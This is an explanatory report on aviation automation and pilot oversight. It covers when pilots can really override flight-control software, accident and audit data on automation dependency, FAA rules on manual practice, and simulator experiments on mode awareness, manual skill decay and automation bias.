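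Auto GCAS compares favourably with MCAS because it acts late and briefly, against a danger that a pilot would almost never choose. MCAS acted early in the flight and repeatedly, relying on one sensor, in conditions where the crew had good reason to want the opposite of what it did.

Fitting such a system to airliners would not solve the Germanwings problem. If the system kept the fighter version's override, a determined pilot could cancel the pull-up. Without an override, wrong position or terrain data could force a needless manoeuvre, as false data did on Qantas 72. Designers have to decide which danger is more common and which is easier to reduce by other means.

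### What a pilot needs in order to override

A right to overrule the software becomes a real override only under certain conditions. The pilot has to know that the function exists, recognise that it is acting, have a control that works, and have time to use it. The accidents failed these conditions in different places:

| Flight | Knew of the function? | Recognised its action? | Had a working control? | Had time? |
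|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the evening before | No | Yes, as unwanted trim | Yes, the cut-out switches | Yes |
| Lion Air 610 | No | In part; the captain kept countering the trim | Yes, but the crew did not use the switches | Yes, several minutes |
| Ethiopian 302 | Yes, from written instructions | Apparently, since the crew used the switches | In part; the hand wheel would not turn | Little, and less as speed rose |
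| Qantas 72, first pitch-down | Yes, but not of its flaw | Not in time | None that acted quickly enough | No, under two seconds |
| JetBlue 1230 | Not of the fault | Not in time | None known to have been of use | No, four or five seconds |
| Germanwings 9525, the captain | Yes | Very probably | No, he was locked out | Yes, about ten minutes |

Knowing about the function is the least strict of the four. The Lion Air crew that survived did not know about MCAS, but they recognised its effect and had a general-purpose control to stop it. Knowledge still makes recognition faster and more likely. A general control, such as a switch that cuts power to the trim motor, covers faults that nobody has described yet.

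A control can also work as designed and still not let the crew recover the aircraft. The Ethiopian crew's switches worked as Boeing had built them to, but at that speed the remaining way to move the stabiliser required more strength than the pilots had. A manufacturer that relies on an override therefore has to test the whole recovery in the conditions under which crews will need it, including with all the other alarms sounding.

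Time sets the firmest limit on a pilot's ability to overrule the software. Training and clearer displays can help a crew that has minutes to respond, and might well have saved Lion Air 610, but they can do almost nothing about a two-second command from a flight-control computer. Protection against faults that fast has to come from cross-checked sensors, redundant computers whose majority output overrides a faulty one, and limits on how far any single function can move the controls. The pilot in command remains responsible for the flight during those seconds but cannot act quickly enough to protect it.

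## Counts of accidents, audits of airlines and rules on manual practice

An accident report cannot show how many other crews noticed the same wrong mode in time. Records covering many flights give a better idea, but most still start from flights where something went wrong.

### Falling accident rates

Fatal accidents have become rarer as automation has spread. The five-year average number of fatal accidents has fallen steadily since the early 1990s, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *2021 Safety Report* (2022). Air traffic grew for most of that period, so the risk per flight must have fallen faster than the number of accidents. In 2020 and 2021, however, fewer flights alone could have lowered the number, because the pandemic cut passenger numbers by 60 percent in 2020 and left them 49 percent below the 2019 level in 2021.

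ICAO counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, up from 66 in 2023, according to Aviation Today's *ICAO Warns of Rising Air Safety Risks as Global Flight Activity Hits*. The rate rose to 2.56 per million departures. Only ten of the accidents were fatal, but deaths went up from 72 to 296. Yearly deaths are a poor guide to safety because the loss of one full airliner can account for more than half of them. The increase in accidents is somewhat larger than chance usually produces, so it may reflect a real change in safety, but one bad year does not reverse a three-decade decline.

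Automation is only one possible reason for that decline. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), the fullest American review of how airline crews use automation, lists many others, including more reliable engines, standard procedures, better simulators, training in crew cooperation, and approaches that give pilots a defined descent path to the runway. Airlines also installed collision and terrain warnings and began to share safety data. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, one of the two joint FAA and industry bodies that commissioned the report, set out in 1998 to cut the fatality rate of US airlines by 80 percent by 2007. It reported a cut of 83 percent, which it attributed to its own programme of safety measures.

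All of these improvements arrived in the same decades, often on the same aircraft. A new airliner with a better autopilot usually also had better engines and a terrain alarm, which the Air Inter A320 at Strasbourg lacked. To isolate the autopilot's effect, researchers would need to compare similar aircraft flying similar routes with different amounts of automation, and no airline has a reason to run that comparison. The decline is hard to reconcile with the claim that automation has made flying much more dangerous, but the other improvements could easily mask a smaller harm.

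### The 2013 working group and its sources

In 1996 the FAA's Human Factors Team had already reported that crews had trouble managing automation and keeping track of what the aircraft was doing, regardless of manufacturer or airline. The team thought that designers, pilots and regulators all knew too little about human performance. Some of its recommendations led to changes, including the certification rules on mode displays and crew error.

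The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group set out to update that work. Its three chairs came from the FAA, the main American pilots' union and the airlines' trade association, and its members included Airbus and Boeing staff and two academic specialists in automation. This membership gave the group access to data that outsiders rarely see. It also meant that almost any recommendation would require money or effort from some member's employer.

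The group read reports on 26 accidents and 20 major incidents worldwide. All had happened since the 1996 study, and investigators had finished their reports by July 2009. Strasbourg and Nagoya happened too early to be included, and the final reports on Amsterdam, flight 447 and the Asiana crash came too late, so the 26 accidents are separate evidence on the same problems.

The other sources were closer to everyday flying. The group studied 734 reports that pilots and controllers had voluntarily submitted to an American incident-reporting system between 2001 and 2007. It interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organisation. It also obtained summary data on 9,155 flights from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. The group could read the observers' written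 accounts of more than 2,200 cases in which they had rated a crew's use of automation as poor or outstanding.

Each source has a different weakness. Volunteers write their reports from memory, and the number of reports about a problem depends on how willing people are to report it. Investigators have recorder data but often cannot learn what a dead pilot intended. Cockpit observers see flights that end normally, but crews who know they are being watched may fly more carefully.

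### What the percentages count

The working group classified each accident by the problems investigators had described. An accident could fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Problem that investigators described | Share of the accidents | Number out of 26 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual handling error | Over 60% | At least 16 |
| Pilots out of the control loop and unprepared to take over | Over 50% | At least 14 |
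| Reliance on automation reduced the pilots' awareness | Over 50% | At least 14 |
| Error in selecting a mode | 27% | 7 |
| Pilots overconfident in the automation | About 25% | 6 or 7 |
| Aircraft malfunction | 15% | 4 |

The group chose these 26 accidents because they bore on how crews manage the flight path. It warned that the percentages do not show how common a problem is in general. With so few cases, one more or less changes a percentage by about four points.

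The manual handling category is too broad for its figure to be strong evidence that pilots have lost their flying skills. It includes poor control of height, direction or speed, but also setting the wrong flaps or engine power and missing a taxiway. Some pilots made the error because they had not realised that the autopilot or autothrottle had disconnected, which is primarily a failure of monitoring rather than skill.

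Almost every group that the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual skill, but few could offer direct evidence, because airlines did not usually collect data on it. Interviewees also disagreed about what manual skill consists of and how much of it a pilot needs. Widespread concern among trainers is a good reason to measure the decline, but it doesn't show how large it is.

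Pilots relied too heavily on automation for several reasons. Some lacked confidence in their own flying and were more comfortable letting the automation handle difficult situations. Others worked for airlines that told them to use it whenever possible. The automation's reliability also contributed, because a pilot who has checked a correct display thousands of times has little reason to expect an error the next time. Pilots who are unsure of flying by hand also tend to avoid it, and the lack of practice can make them less sure.

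### Mode errors among crews that followed procedure

According to the observers' written accounts, the way crews used modes contributed to more than 40 percent of the poor ratings for use of automation, both during take-off and climb and during descent and landing. Some of these crews had followed their procedures, announcing the modes correctly and cross-checking them, but still became confused about what the aircraft would do.

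Crews that avoided mode confusion tended to know more about the automation than their procedures required and to discuss in advance what it would do. Several airlines told the working group that they had put too much emphasis on calling out modes and too little on what the modes meant for the aircraft's path. For example, a pilot can read "vertical speed" aloud without realizing that the engines cannot sustain the selected climb.

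The accounts are useful evidence about how good crews work, but they cannot show how often ordinary crews get confused. They came from the two ends of the rating scale, so they left out the many flights on which the crew's use of automation was merely adequate.

Errors in programming the flight management system were the most common problem with pilots' inputs in the voluntary incident reports. Many led to sideways deviations, usually because the aircraft accurately followed a wrong route that the crew had entered. One airline described a height restriction that its pilots could type into the computer normally. The entry looked right, but the computer produced wrong guidance. A quick check of the screen would not have caught this, since the pilot had entered what the controller asked for.

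Training left many pilots to learn the flight management system on the job. In a 2011 Boeing survey that the group cites, 61 percent of pilots said they had repeatedly had difficulty with it during their first six months on their current aircraft. Only 25 percent thought their training had prepared them adequately. These are pilots' own judgments, not measurements of performance, but pilots are well placed to make them.

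### The successes that few people record

The first finding of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group is that pilots frequently reduce risks before they become incidents, and that the aviation system depends on this. Only one flight in ten followed the plan the crew had originally entered in the computer. Crews had to manage bad weather on almost 60 percent of flights, and observers recorded an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent.

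Investigators cited a malfunction in 15 percent of the accidents, a smaller share than observers had recorded on ordinary flights. The two shares are not directly comparable, because an observer can note any faulty component, while an investigator cites a malfunction only if it played a part in the accident. Treating them as comparable would imply that flights with a malfunction were no more likely to crash than flights without one, which understates the risk. The figures still show that crews deal with a great many malfunctions without harm.

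The working group reports that regulators may accept less precise or less thoroughly assured systems if they expect vigilant pilots to compensate. For example, some holding patterns stored in flight management databases are wrong, and pilots are supposed to check them against a chart they may not be using. Boeing similarly relied on pilots when it assumed they would recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim.

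Few sources record such successes. The group worried that designers and regulators who see only pilots' errors might remove the means pilots use to prevent accidents.

These data are the best evidence so far that having people in command makes flights safer, but they do not show by how much. Adapting to a new route or a rain shower is routine work, and few of those flights would have crashed if the pilots had adapted badly. The observers did not estimate how many accidents the crews prevented. Crews also do some of the work only because the automation cannot, such as reprogramming the computer after a controller changes the route.

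A bad decision can also go unnoticed when the flight ends normally. Airlines usually require a crew to abandon an approach if the aircraft is not at a steady speed and on a steady path by a certain height. In the audit data, crews continued 97 percent of such unstable approaches, and all of these ended in a safe landing. About one in ten exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly too far along the runway. Of the few crews that abandoned the approach, 98 percent exceeded a limit while doing so, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

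Crews can therefore learn from experience that breaking the rule works and following it is awkward. If one in 100,000 continued unstable approaches ended in a crash, a sample of this size would probably contain no crashes, and a pilot could break the rule for a whole career without seeing the danger. The Asiana crew that continued an unstable approach at San Francisco may have landed safely from many such approaches before.

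### Is dependency on automation increasing?

ICAO (2019) published a working paper for its Assembly with proposals for countries to identify automation dependency and take steps to reduce it. Automation dependency means accepting what the automation does without adequately checking that it is what was wanted. The paper also included a proposal for a panel on training and licensing to look for ways to maintain pilots' manual skills.

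Accident reports are a poor guide to whether dependency on automation is becoming more common. Whoever classifies an accident has to judge from an investigator's account whether the crew relied on the automation without checking it. Investigators may have become more likely to describe such behaviour after flight 447 and the 2013 working group drew attention to it, which would raise the share of reports describing it even if pilots behaved as before. Airliners have also become more automated, so crews have more automation to depend on.

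A larger problem is that a count of accidents cannot show how often crews behave the same way on flights that end safely. Pilots were overconfident in the automation in about a quarter of the accidents the working group studied. If crews were also overconfident on 5 percent of ordinary flights, an overconfident crew would be about six times as likely as any other to have an accident of this kind, but if the rate on ordinary flights were 25 percent, there would be no association.

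Cockpit observers could supply the missing number by applying the same definition to ordinary flights. They would also have trouble, because a pilot who only looks at a correct display can appear the same from behind as one who checks it.

In 2025, ICAO's training and licensing panel was still reviewing automation dependency and possible ways to reduce it, according to *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)* (Straume, 2025), a paper for the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations.

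### Airlines that discourage manual flight

A pilot can practise manual flight only if the airline allows it. In its 2016 audit, the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General examined nine airlines chosen at random from 81. Two of the nine discouraged pilots from flying by hand in normal conditions. Because the sample was so small, the true share among all 81 airlines could be from about 3 to 60 percent.

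One of the two airlines told its pilots to "fly the aircraft with the highest level of automation" and to limit manual flight to "low-threat" environments. The auditors noted this seemed consistent with the FAA's advice. But the airline's senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. In effect, the policy came close to forbidding manual practice.

An airline has good reasons for such a policy. The autopilot usually flies more precisely than a person and leaves the crew more time to watch for traffic and talk to controllers. Some newer arrival routes are too complex or too exact for pilots to fly by hand, and seven of the ten busiest American airports greatly increased their use of satellite-based arrivals between 2010 and 2013. On any given flight, the autopilot may well be the safer choice. The harm comes later, if a pilot with little practice has to take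 over when the system fails. An airline that decides whether to allow manual flying one flight at a time will therefore tend to allow too little of it.

Training did not reliably make up for the lost practice. None of the initial simulator programmes that the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend flying by hand. One airline emphasised manual flying for first officers, while another encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. A pilot who conducted checks for the FAA said that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to limit their chances of making a mistake. A pilot could therefore pass a check while showing little manual flying skill.

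Monitoring received even less attention. Only 5 of 19 simulator training plans mentioned it specifically. Eight of the nine airlines covered it in their courses on crew cooperation, so pilots learned more about it than the plans show. But such courses teach little about how to divide attention between several tasks. FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess a pilot's monitoring except by listening for callouts. Callouts are easy to count, but they don't show whether a pilot noticed a problem late or read a mode without understanding it.

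The auditors also cited a 1994 NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 major airline accidents, or 84 percent. The study covered only accidents in which the flight crew had played a part. It supports the view that poor monitoring is common in such accidents, but the 84 percent figure does not apply to all accidents.

### Rules that count landings

US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days, under 14 CFR 121.439. This rule prevents pilots from carrying passengers after a long absence from the controls, and airlines can easily check that it is met.

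The rule counts events, though, not time at the controls. A pilot who turns the autopilot on at 500 feet after take-off and off at 1,000 feet before landing flies by hand for two or three minutes per flight. Three such flights satisfy the rule with less than ten minutes of manual flying in three months, none of it at the altitude where flight 447 stalled.

The FAA has added other measures, which differ in what they ask for and in whether airlines have to comply:

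| Measure | Binding on airlines? | What it asks for | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 121.439 | Yes | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Time spent flying by hand, and how well |
| Safety alerts 13002 (2013) and 17007 (2017) | No | More opportunity for manual flight | Whether pilots fly by hand more often |
| Pilot training rule of 2013 | Yes, from 2019 | Simulator practice in specified manoeuvres | Practice on ordinary flights |
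| Advisory Circular 120-123 (2022) | No | Airline policies and training for managing the flight path | How much practice each pilot gets |

The 2013 training rule fits the known accidents best. It requires pilots to practice recovering from stalls and extreme attitudes, flying just above stalling speed, and handling unreliable speed readings. They must also fly an arrival and a departure by hand and pass a test on both. These exercises cover much of what the BEA thought the flight 447 crew had lacked. American airlines did not have to comply until ten years after that crash.

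Simulator training can include dangerous situations that no airline would create on a real flight, but sessions are infrequent and pilots often know what is coming. Trainers told the working group that the standard manual exercises were so familiar and repetitive that they might not reveal a pilot's underlying skill. Manual flying on ordinary flights is more frequent and less predictable, but nearly always takes place when everything is working. Pilots probably need both kinds of practice, and a record of one cannot replace a record of the other.

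### What the FAA did after the audit

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA could not determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA had encouraged manual flying in its 2013 alert but had not checked whether airlines had responded. The auditors recommended standards for judging whether pilots got enough manual practice in training, and measures that airlines could use to train and evaluate monitoring.

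The FAA agreed to the recommendation on manual flying but pointed to the training rule it had already issued. The auditors replied that the agency had not explained how it knew the new exercises would be enough. On monitoring, the FAA refused to base training on metrics and promised guidance on the duties of the pilot monitoring by the end of January 2017. The auditors considered both recommendations unresolved when the audit appeared in January 2016.

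The guidance on pilot monitoring came out in 2017, the year of the second safety alert. The new training requirements took effect in 2019, and the circular on managing the flight path followed in 2022. Pilots and airlines now have clearer instructions than they had at the time of the audit. But the auditors had complained about a lack of measurement, and an alert or a circular does not measure anything by itself. They wanted tasks that could be measured, for example by how reliably a pilot notices a change in the autopilot's settings.

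Some of the counting is technically easy, since two of the nine airlines in the audit already analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. The same data could show which pilots, routes and aircraft have the least manual flying, and an airline could then offer those pilots more simulator sessions. Minutes of manual flight don't measure how well a pilot flies when the autopilot disconnects without warning, so somebody still has to test that.

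## Simulator and laboratory experiments on monitoring and manual skill

In a simulator, researchers can give the same problem to many pilots and count how many notice it in time. They can also switch the automation off and see which parts of the job pilots can still do.

### Looking at the mode display

In the early 1990s Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who study how people work with complex machines, had 20 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737 training simulator. They chose tasks to show whether the pilots knew what the flight management system was doing and would do next. The pilots handled routine work well. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of the active mode or not knowing how the modes affected one another. These gaps showed up mainly in unusual or hurried situations.

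When a pilot misses a mode change, an experimenter can't tell whether the pilot never looked at the display or looked and misunderstood it, so Randall Mumaw, Sarter and Christopher Wickens tracked pilots' eyes. Their 20 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each made an hour-long simulator flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles, with real checklists, a controller on the radio and several events that tested monitoring. Afterwards they took a test of what they knew about the automation.

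The pilots looked at speed, altitude and the other basic readings far more than at the mode display. They often failed to check a mode they had just selected, or to notice when the automation had changed the mode. Sometimes they looked at the mode letters but did not work out what the mode would make the aircraft do.

*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* warns that a person can look at an indication without understanding it, or be aware of information without having looked straight at it. For instance, a pilot may infer the mode from the way the aircraft is moving. Looking mostly at speed and altitude is also sensible, since those readings reveal most dangers, but they may reveal a wrong mode late. On the Turkish Airlines flight at Amsterdam, the throttles closed while the speed was still high enough to look normal.

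Missing a mode change does less harm if the pilot can work out the problem afterwards. In another simulator experiment, twelve 747 pilots had to deal with an unexpected and difficult climb instruction and two mode problems. All of them struggled at some point, and nearly all failed to diagnose what had gone wrong, although they found many different ways to recover. The captains did not do significantly better than the first officers, but with only 12 pilots, the experiment could have missed a difference unless it was very large.

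*How role assignment impacts decision-making in high-risk environments* describes a bigger experiment that also compared captains with first officers. In it, 62 airline pilots wore eye-trackers and made a decision during an approach. The pilot monitoring decided later than the pilot flying, whether the one monitoring was a captain or a first officer. A later decision isn't always worse, but captains spend many flights as the pilot monitoring, and being in command did not offset the delay.

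### Hand-flying and recent practice

*The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline in a simulator. Each pilot flew an approach by hand in a crosswind, with one engine shut down and no autothrottle or flight director. At the height where the pilot had to decide whether to land, cloud still hid the runway, so the pilot had to climb away on one engine. An examiner graded the flying, and the simulator recorded the aircraft's path and control movements. Ebbatson and his colleagues published the work in a journal in 2010.

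The examiners judged that 78 percent of the pilots flew to the standard the airline wanted. The other 22 percent were tolerable but noticeably weaker. All of them had just passed their regular proficiency check.

Total flying hours did not correlate with any measure of performance. The number of approaches a pilot had flown by hand in the past month, which ranged from zero to ten and averaged three, did correlate with performance after Ebbatson allowed for total hours. The strongest correlation (0.44) was with airspeed control, as pilots with more recent practice held a steadier speed on the approach. Recent practice would account for about a fifth of the variation between pilots in how steadily they held their speed.

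Ebbatson also concluded that recent practice matters more than a career's worth of hand-flying, but his figures support this less firmly than they seem to. Of roughly 74 measures, 12 had a statistically significant link with recent practice and six with career hours on less automated aircraft. However, the reported probabilities imply a one-sided test for recent practice and a two-sided test, which is harder to pass, for career hours. A correlation of 0.38 has a probability of 0.005 in the results for recent practice and 0.010 in those for career hours. With a two-sided test for both, five links with recent practice would remain, against six with career hours, and chance alone would produce three or four in each set. The airspeed link would still be clearly significant, though, and career hours had no link with how accurately pilots held their path or speed.

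The best evidence on recent practice comes from a larger experiment, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016), which tested 126 pilots chosen at random by a European airline. Random selection removes a likely source of error, because volunteers for a test of flying skill may be unusually good at it. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown, in a gusty wind with cloud down to 270 feet, and the pilots had to fly the rest of the approach by hand.

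The pilots formed four groups, whose make-up appears in Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, a second analysis of the same data:

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average total flying hours | Average landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
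| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The short-haul pilots stayed closer to the approach path. *Flying the Needles* found that recent practice predicted accuracy significantly better than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. Rank and age had only minor effects. Comparing four groups makes this result more convincing than comparing only young and old pilots would. Short-haul captains were on average seven years older than long-haul first officers, so they should have flown less accurately if age were the main cause of poor accuracy.

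The design could not separate the effect of recent practice from that of aircraft type. Short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots an A340, which is over four times as heavy. Airbus built the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues assume that pilots can control both with similar precision, but the experiment did not test that assumption. It also counted landings rather than minutes of manual flying, so it cannot show how much manual flying a pilot needs.

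*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, gives a sense of how much the loss of accuracy matters. In that study, 7 of 27 long-haul captains strayed outside the limits for a licence test, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. Chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 7 times in 100. The captains' typical deviation from the path was more than twice as large as the first officers', a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. The captains were 20 years older than the first officers, so this comparison is weaker than the one between all four groups.

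In Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), thirty airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation and performed below the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence. Haslbeck and Kirchner's paper adds that these pilots had overrated their own skills. However, 77 percent of Ebbatson's pilots thought that flying highly automated aircraft had weakened their skills.

### The thinking that manual flight needs

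A pilot flying without automation has to control the aircraft by hand, know where it is, remember what comes next on the route and recognise when an instrument is wrong. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' control of the aircraft had barely declined, but they had forgotten much of what they had learned about procedures.

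Airline pilots who use automation still fly, so their skills might fade differently from those of pilots who stop flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active 747-400 pilots with an average of 17,844 flying hours. Only two ever practised with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon without the route computer.

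The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. Each pilot flew two approaches by hand, and together they left the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway only three times in 64 opportunities. Each time, they quickly noticed and abandoned the approach. They were less accurate during the busy few minutes when they had to climb away from the runway. In one of the two hand-flown versions of that climb, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than ten knots.

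The researchers then took away the route computer and its map, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon:

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Find the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the approach | 6 |

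Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Nearly all could still operate the old equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out their position and decide what to do next. Four read out an altitude from the chart and then failed to descend to it.

Faulty instruments caused even more trouble. The researchers switched off the system that normally warns of such faults and did not tell the pilots. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 left their assigned altitude, including all five who did not compare the faulty altimeter with the others.

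The final fault was the one that began the loss of flight 447, a blockage that made every airspeed reading false. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Eight pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they solved the problem, and the other eight had between four and 13.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time. This fell to 11.7 percent when they flew by hand with the flight director and 6.9 percent when they flew by hand without it. An earlier test of 18 pilots by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler looked at the same question. In its account of that test, the Flight Safety Foundation mentions older studies in which pilots using automation sometimes could not say where they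 were.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner's explanation is that pilots keep their skills if they follow the flight while the computer navigates, and lose them if their minds drift. That may well be right, but the correlations don't prove it, because pilots who were already weak at navigation might find it harder to follow the flight. With 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could also be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

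The contrast between the pilots' manual flying and their thinking is easier to trust than its size. A ten-knot speed error and a wrong approach course can't be measured on the same scale, so nobody can say that one skill had faded twice as much as the other. The researchers also chose an airport that most of the pilots had never flown to and told the copilot not to point out mistakes. Both choices made the thinking harder without making the steering much harder.

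Casner found no significant link between recent practice and how well pilots flew by hand, which also seems to conflict with the two larger experiments. But he tested so few pilots, only two of whom practised without any automation, that he was very unlikely to detect a link. He also counted only sizeable errors, while Haslbeck and Hörmann measured small deviations from the path. The most likely explanation for all three results is that lack of practice makes hand-flying less precise, but most pilots can still do it.

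### Watching a system that rarely fails

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) ran the best-known experiments on how well people monitor automation. Forty volunteers, none of whom worked as airline crew, used a desktop flight simulation. In the first experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They had to step in whenever the system missed a fault.

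The automation caught a constant share of faults for some volunteers, while for others it alternated between catching most of them and catching only about half. Volunteers with the alternating system spotted 82 percent of the faults the automation missed, compared with only 33 percent for those with the constant system. In the second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly every fault with either system.

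These results suggest that people choose where to direct their attention. Someone with three tasks benefits more immediately from attending to the steering than from checking a gauge that has been right every time. While the system keeps behaving the same way, nothing prompts them to reconsider. Skipping a check almost never has visible consequences, so each uneventful flight strengthens the habit. When a system fails noticeably every few minutes, the failures prompt people to keep checking.

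More reliable automation can therefore lead to worse monitoring, even among conscientious people. The experiment does not prove this directly, because it compared constant with varying reliability rather than higher with lower reliability. Its automation also failed far more often than an airliner's autopilot, which may go years without a serious error. The same reasoning should apply more strongly to such an autopilot, but a half-hour laboratory session cannot confirm that.

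Worse monitoring does not necessarily mean more accidents. In the experiment, the share of the automation's missed faults that volunteers also missed rose from 18 to 67 percent, nearly fourfold. If a better system had the same effect on its users, fewer faults would go uncaught as long as it failed less than about a quarter as often as the old one. People would be safer overall, but the system's users would be a much weaker backup, and both effects matter in deciding how far to rely on the human check.

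The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss problems it fails to flag. In a 1998 experiment, they and their colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem, and once falsely reported an engine fire. The other engine instruments showed no sign of a fire. All the pilots who received the false alert shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

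This experiment had no group of pilots flying without the aid, so it could not show that the aid caused the errors. A later experiment with students included a group without the aid. Students who relied on an automatic monitor responded correctly to 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without the monitor responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events. The students were novices doing a simple task, but the comparison isolates the effect of the aid.

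Researchers have found the same errors in crews of two, so a second person helps less than one might hope. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) summarise the wider research on automation bias, which has found that experts are prone to it too and that training or instructions have not prevented it.

The 1998 experiment also tested whether making people responsible makes them check the automation. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through their data, and careful people may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. The experiment is one of the few direct tests of the idea behind the pilot in command, and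 it gives little support to the hope that assigning responsibility is enough to make people vigilant.

### Training for surprises

Airline pilots regularly rehearse emergencies in a simulator, usually knowing which ones are coming. Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams (2013) asked whether this prepares them for unexpected emergencies. They gave 18 airline pilots three events from standard training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both in the familiar form used in training and when nothing suggested they were coming.

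When the events took their familiar form, the pilots responded correctly and almost identically. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. The researchers concluded that pilots had learned the response but had little practice in recognising when it was needed. In a simulator session planned as a stall exercise, for example, pilots already expect the stall, so they don't have to recognise it for themselves.

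Annemarie Landman and her colleagues found a similar effect in 2017. Twenty airline pilots recovered from two stalls in a moving simulator, one expected and one unexpected. In the unexpected stall, they had more difficulty following the recovery steps they had practised.

In 2018, a second experiment by Landman's group tested a remedy. Ten pilots practised handling control problems in an unpredictable and varied order, while ten others practised the same problems in a fixed and predictable order. The first group then handled a surprise problem better. This is promising, because an airline can reorder its exercises without buying more simulator time. But the pilots were tested soon after the training, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until an emergency three years later.

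Casner's 2014 experiment suggests that the usual refresher training does not teach pilots to diagnose strange instrument readings. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised this at their airline, but they handled the three instrument faults no better than the rest. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the practice covers a few familiar faults instead of teaching pilots how to deal with an unfamiliar one.

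### Small samples, simulators and single tests

Most of these experiments tested between 12 and 30 pilots, which is enough to reveal a common weakness but too few to estimate how often a rare mistake occurs. If 15 of 16 pilots follow a false airspeed reading into a stall warning, the problem is clearly not confined to a few bad pilots. But if one pilot in 50 would lose control of the aircraft, a sample of 16 would most likely include no such pilot.

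Simulators probably make pilots look better than they are in some ways and worse in others. Pilots in an experiment expect something to go wrong, may be rested, and know they cannot die. Ebbatson thought pilots would usually perform better in a simulator than on a real flight, especially in an emergency. His own pilots had also spent hours flying the simulator just before his test. But experimenters pack several failures into an afternoon, and they often silence the copilot or the warning system that would have helped on a real flight. The error rates are therefore useful for comparing tasks or groups of pilots, but not for estimating how often airline crews make such errors.

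The most serious weakness is that none of the experiments on airline pilots' manual skill measured the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so they don't directly show whether automation erodes skill. They compared pilots who practised more with pilots who practised less. Pilots who are good at hand-flying may enjoy it and so practise more, which would also produce the correlation in Ebbatson's results. This objection is weaker for Haslbeck and Hörmann's results, because a pilot's monthly landings depended mostly on whether the pilot flew short-haul or long-haul.

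Mengelkoch's study did follow people over time, but those people had stopped flying altogether. Nobody seems to have assigned airline pilots to different amounts of manual practice and tested them months later, although an airline could do it at modest cost using the simulator sessions it already runs. In September 2026, Gan and Gan still relied on the experiments by Ebbatson, Casner and Haslbeck for their account of pilots' skills. They concluded that this evidence does not show whether a change in practice by itself alters a person's later ability to detect errors, or how long it takes to restore that ability.

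### Comparison with the accident reports

The experiments support the investigators' view that crews in mode confusion often had the right information in front of them. Competent pilots in a simulator also overlooked mode changes and looked at mode letters without grasping their meaning, which suggests that the pilots in the Strasbourg and San Francisco reports were not exceptionally careless. An airline that dismissed the Asiana crew and changed nothing else would still have many pilots capable of the same mistake.

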